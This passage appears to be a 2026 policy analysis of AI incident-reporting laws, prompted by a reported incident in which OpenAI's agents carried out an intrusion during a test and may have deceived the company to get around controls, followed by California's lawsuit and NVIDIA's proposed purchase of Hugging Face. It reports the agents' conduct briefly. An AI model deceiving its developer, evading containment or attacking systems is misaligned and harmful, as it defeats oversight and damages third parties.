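OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident under the main state laws on advanced AI. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death, and did not apply.

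The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The incident must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this condition the hardest to meet, because the intrusion caused no injuries and only limited financial damage. It was also unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every means available to complete the task.

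They argue that such laws require a company to report only if deception occurred, but a government may need the report to tell whether it did. Even a mandatory report could contain little more than the date and a short summary. They want laws to cover unexpected behaviour and security failures, including those involving models that the public cannot use. They would reduce the burden on companies through confidentiality and later deadlines for incidents that need no immediate government response.

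OpenAI's technical report answers several questions that Arnold and Llerena raised in July. It describes earlier warnings, how the company detected the behaviour and when it restricted the models. Voluntary disclosure can therefore produce much more detail than these laws require. But another company could publish far less after a similar incident, and Arnold and Llerena warn that the more open company would then attract more scrutiny.

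California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections. OpenAI's technical report may become important evidence, since it records that staff allowed a test to continue after the June alert. The report could also help OpenAI, because it describes the company's attempts to contain the agents and the previously unknown weaknesses they exploited.

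The lawsuit could establish whether a developer is responsible for attacks that its agents carry out during a test. In August, a security executive at NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against the SAFE proposal, but companies may be more cautious about joining now that a state has sued one that disclosed its mistakes in detail. A limited safe harbour could keep a prompt, honest report from being used as evidence, while leaving the company liable for careless testing that investigators could prove by other means.

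### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In its announcement, NVIDIA promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that users could choose their own chips and cloud services. It also suggested that its money and engineers could make the site more reliable and safer, which could help because checking millions of uploads takes both staff and computing power.

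The US Justice Department is examining how NVIDIA's Hugging Face deal would affect competition. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, cites a Reuters report that officials want to know whether NVIDIA would control an essential route for distributing AI and could use it against rivals. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects NVIDIA's promise of neutrality to be the central issue in American and European reviews.

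The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that NVIDIA's recent leadership changes had not derailed the plan. Jensen Huang left as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December.

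The promises about chips and clouds do not cover how Hugging Face would handle a complaint against its owner. NVIDIA is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. If someone reported a serious flaw in one of them, Hugging Face might have to warn users about its parent company's product or remove it. The sale would also put two of the five named drafters of SAFE under the same ownership. An outside reviewer with access to the hub's records could check whether Hugging Face treated NVIDIA's models like everyone else's, but NVIDIA's announcement includes no such arrangement.
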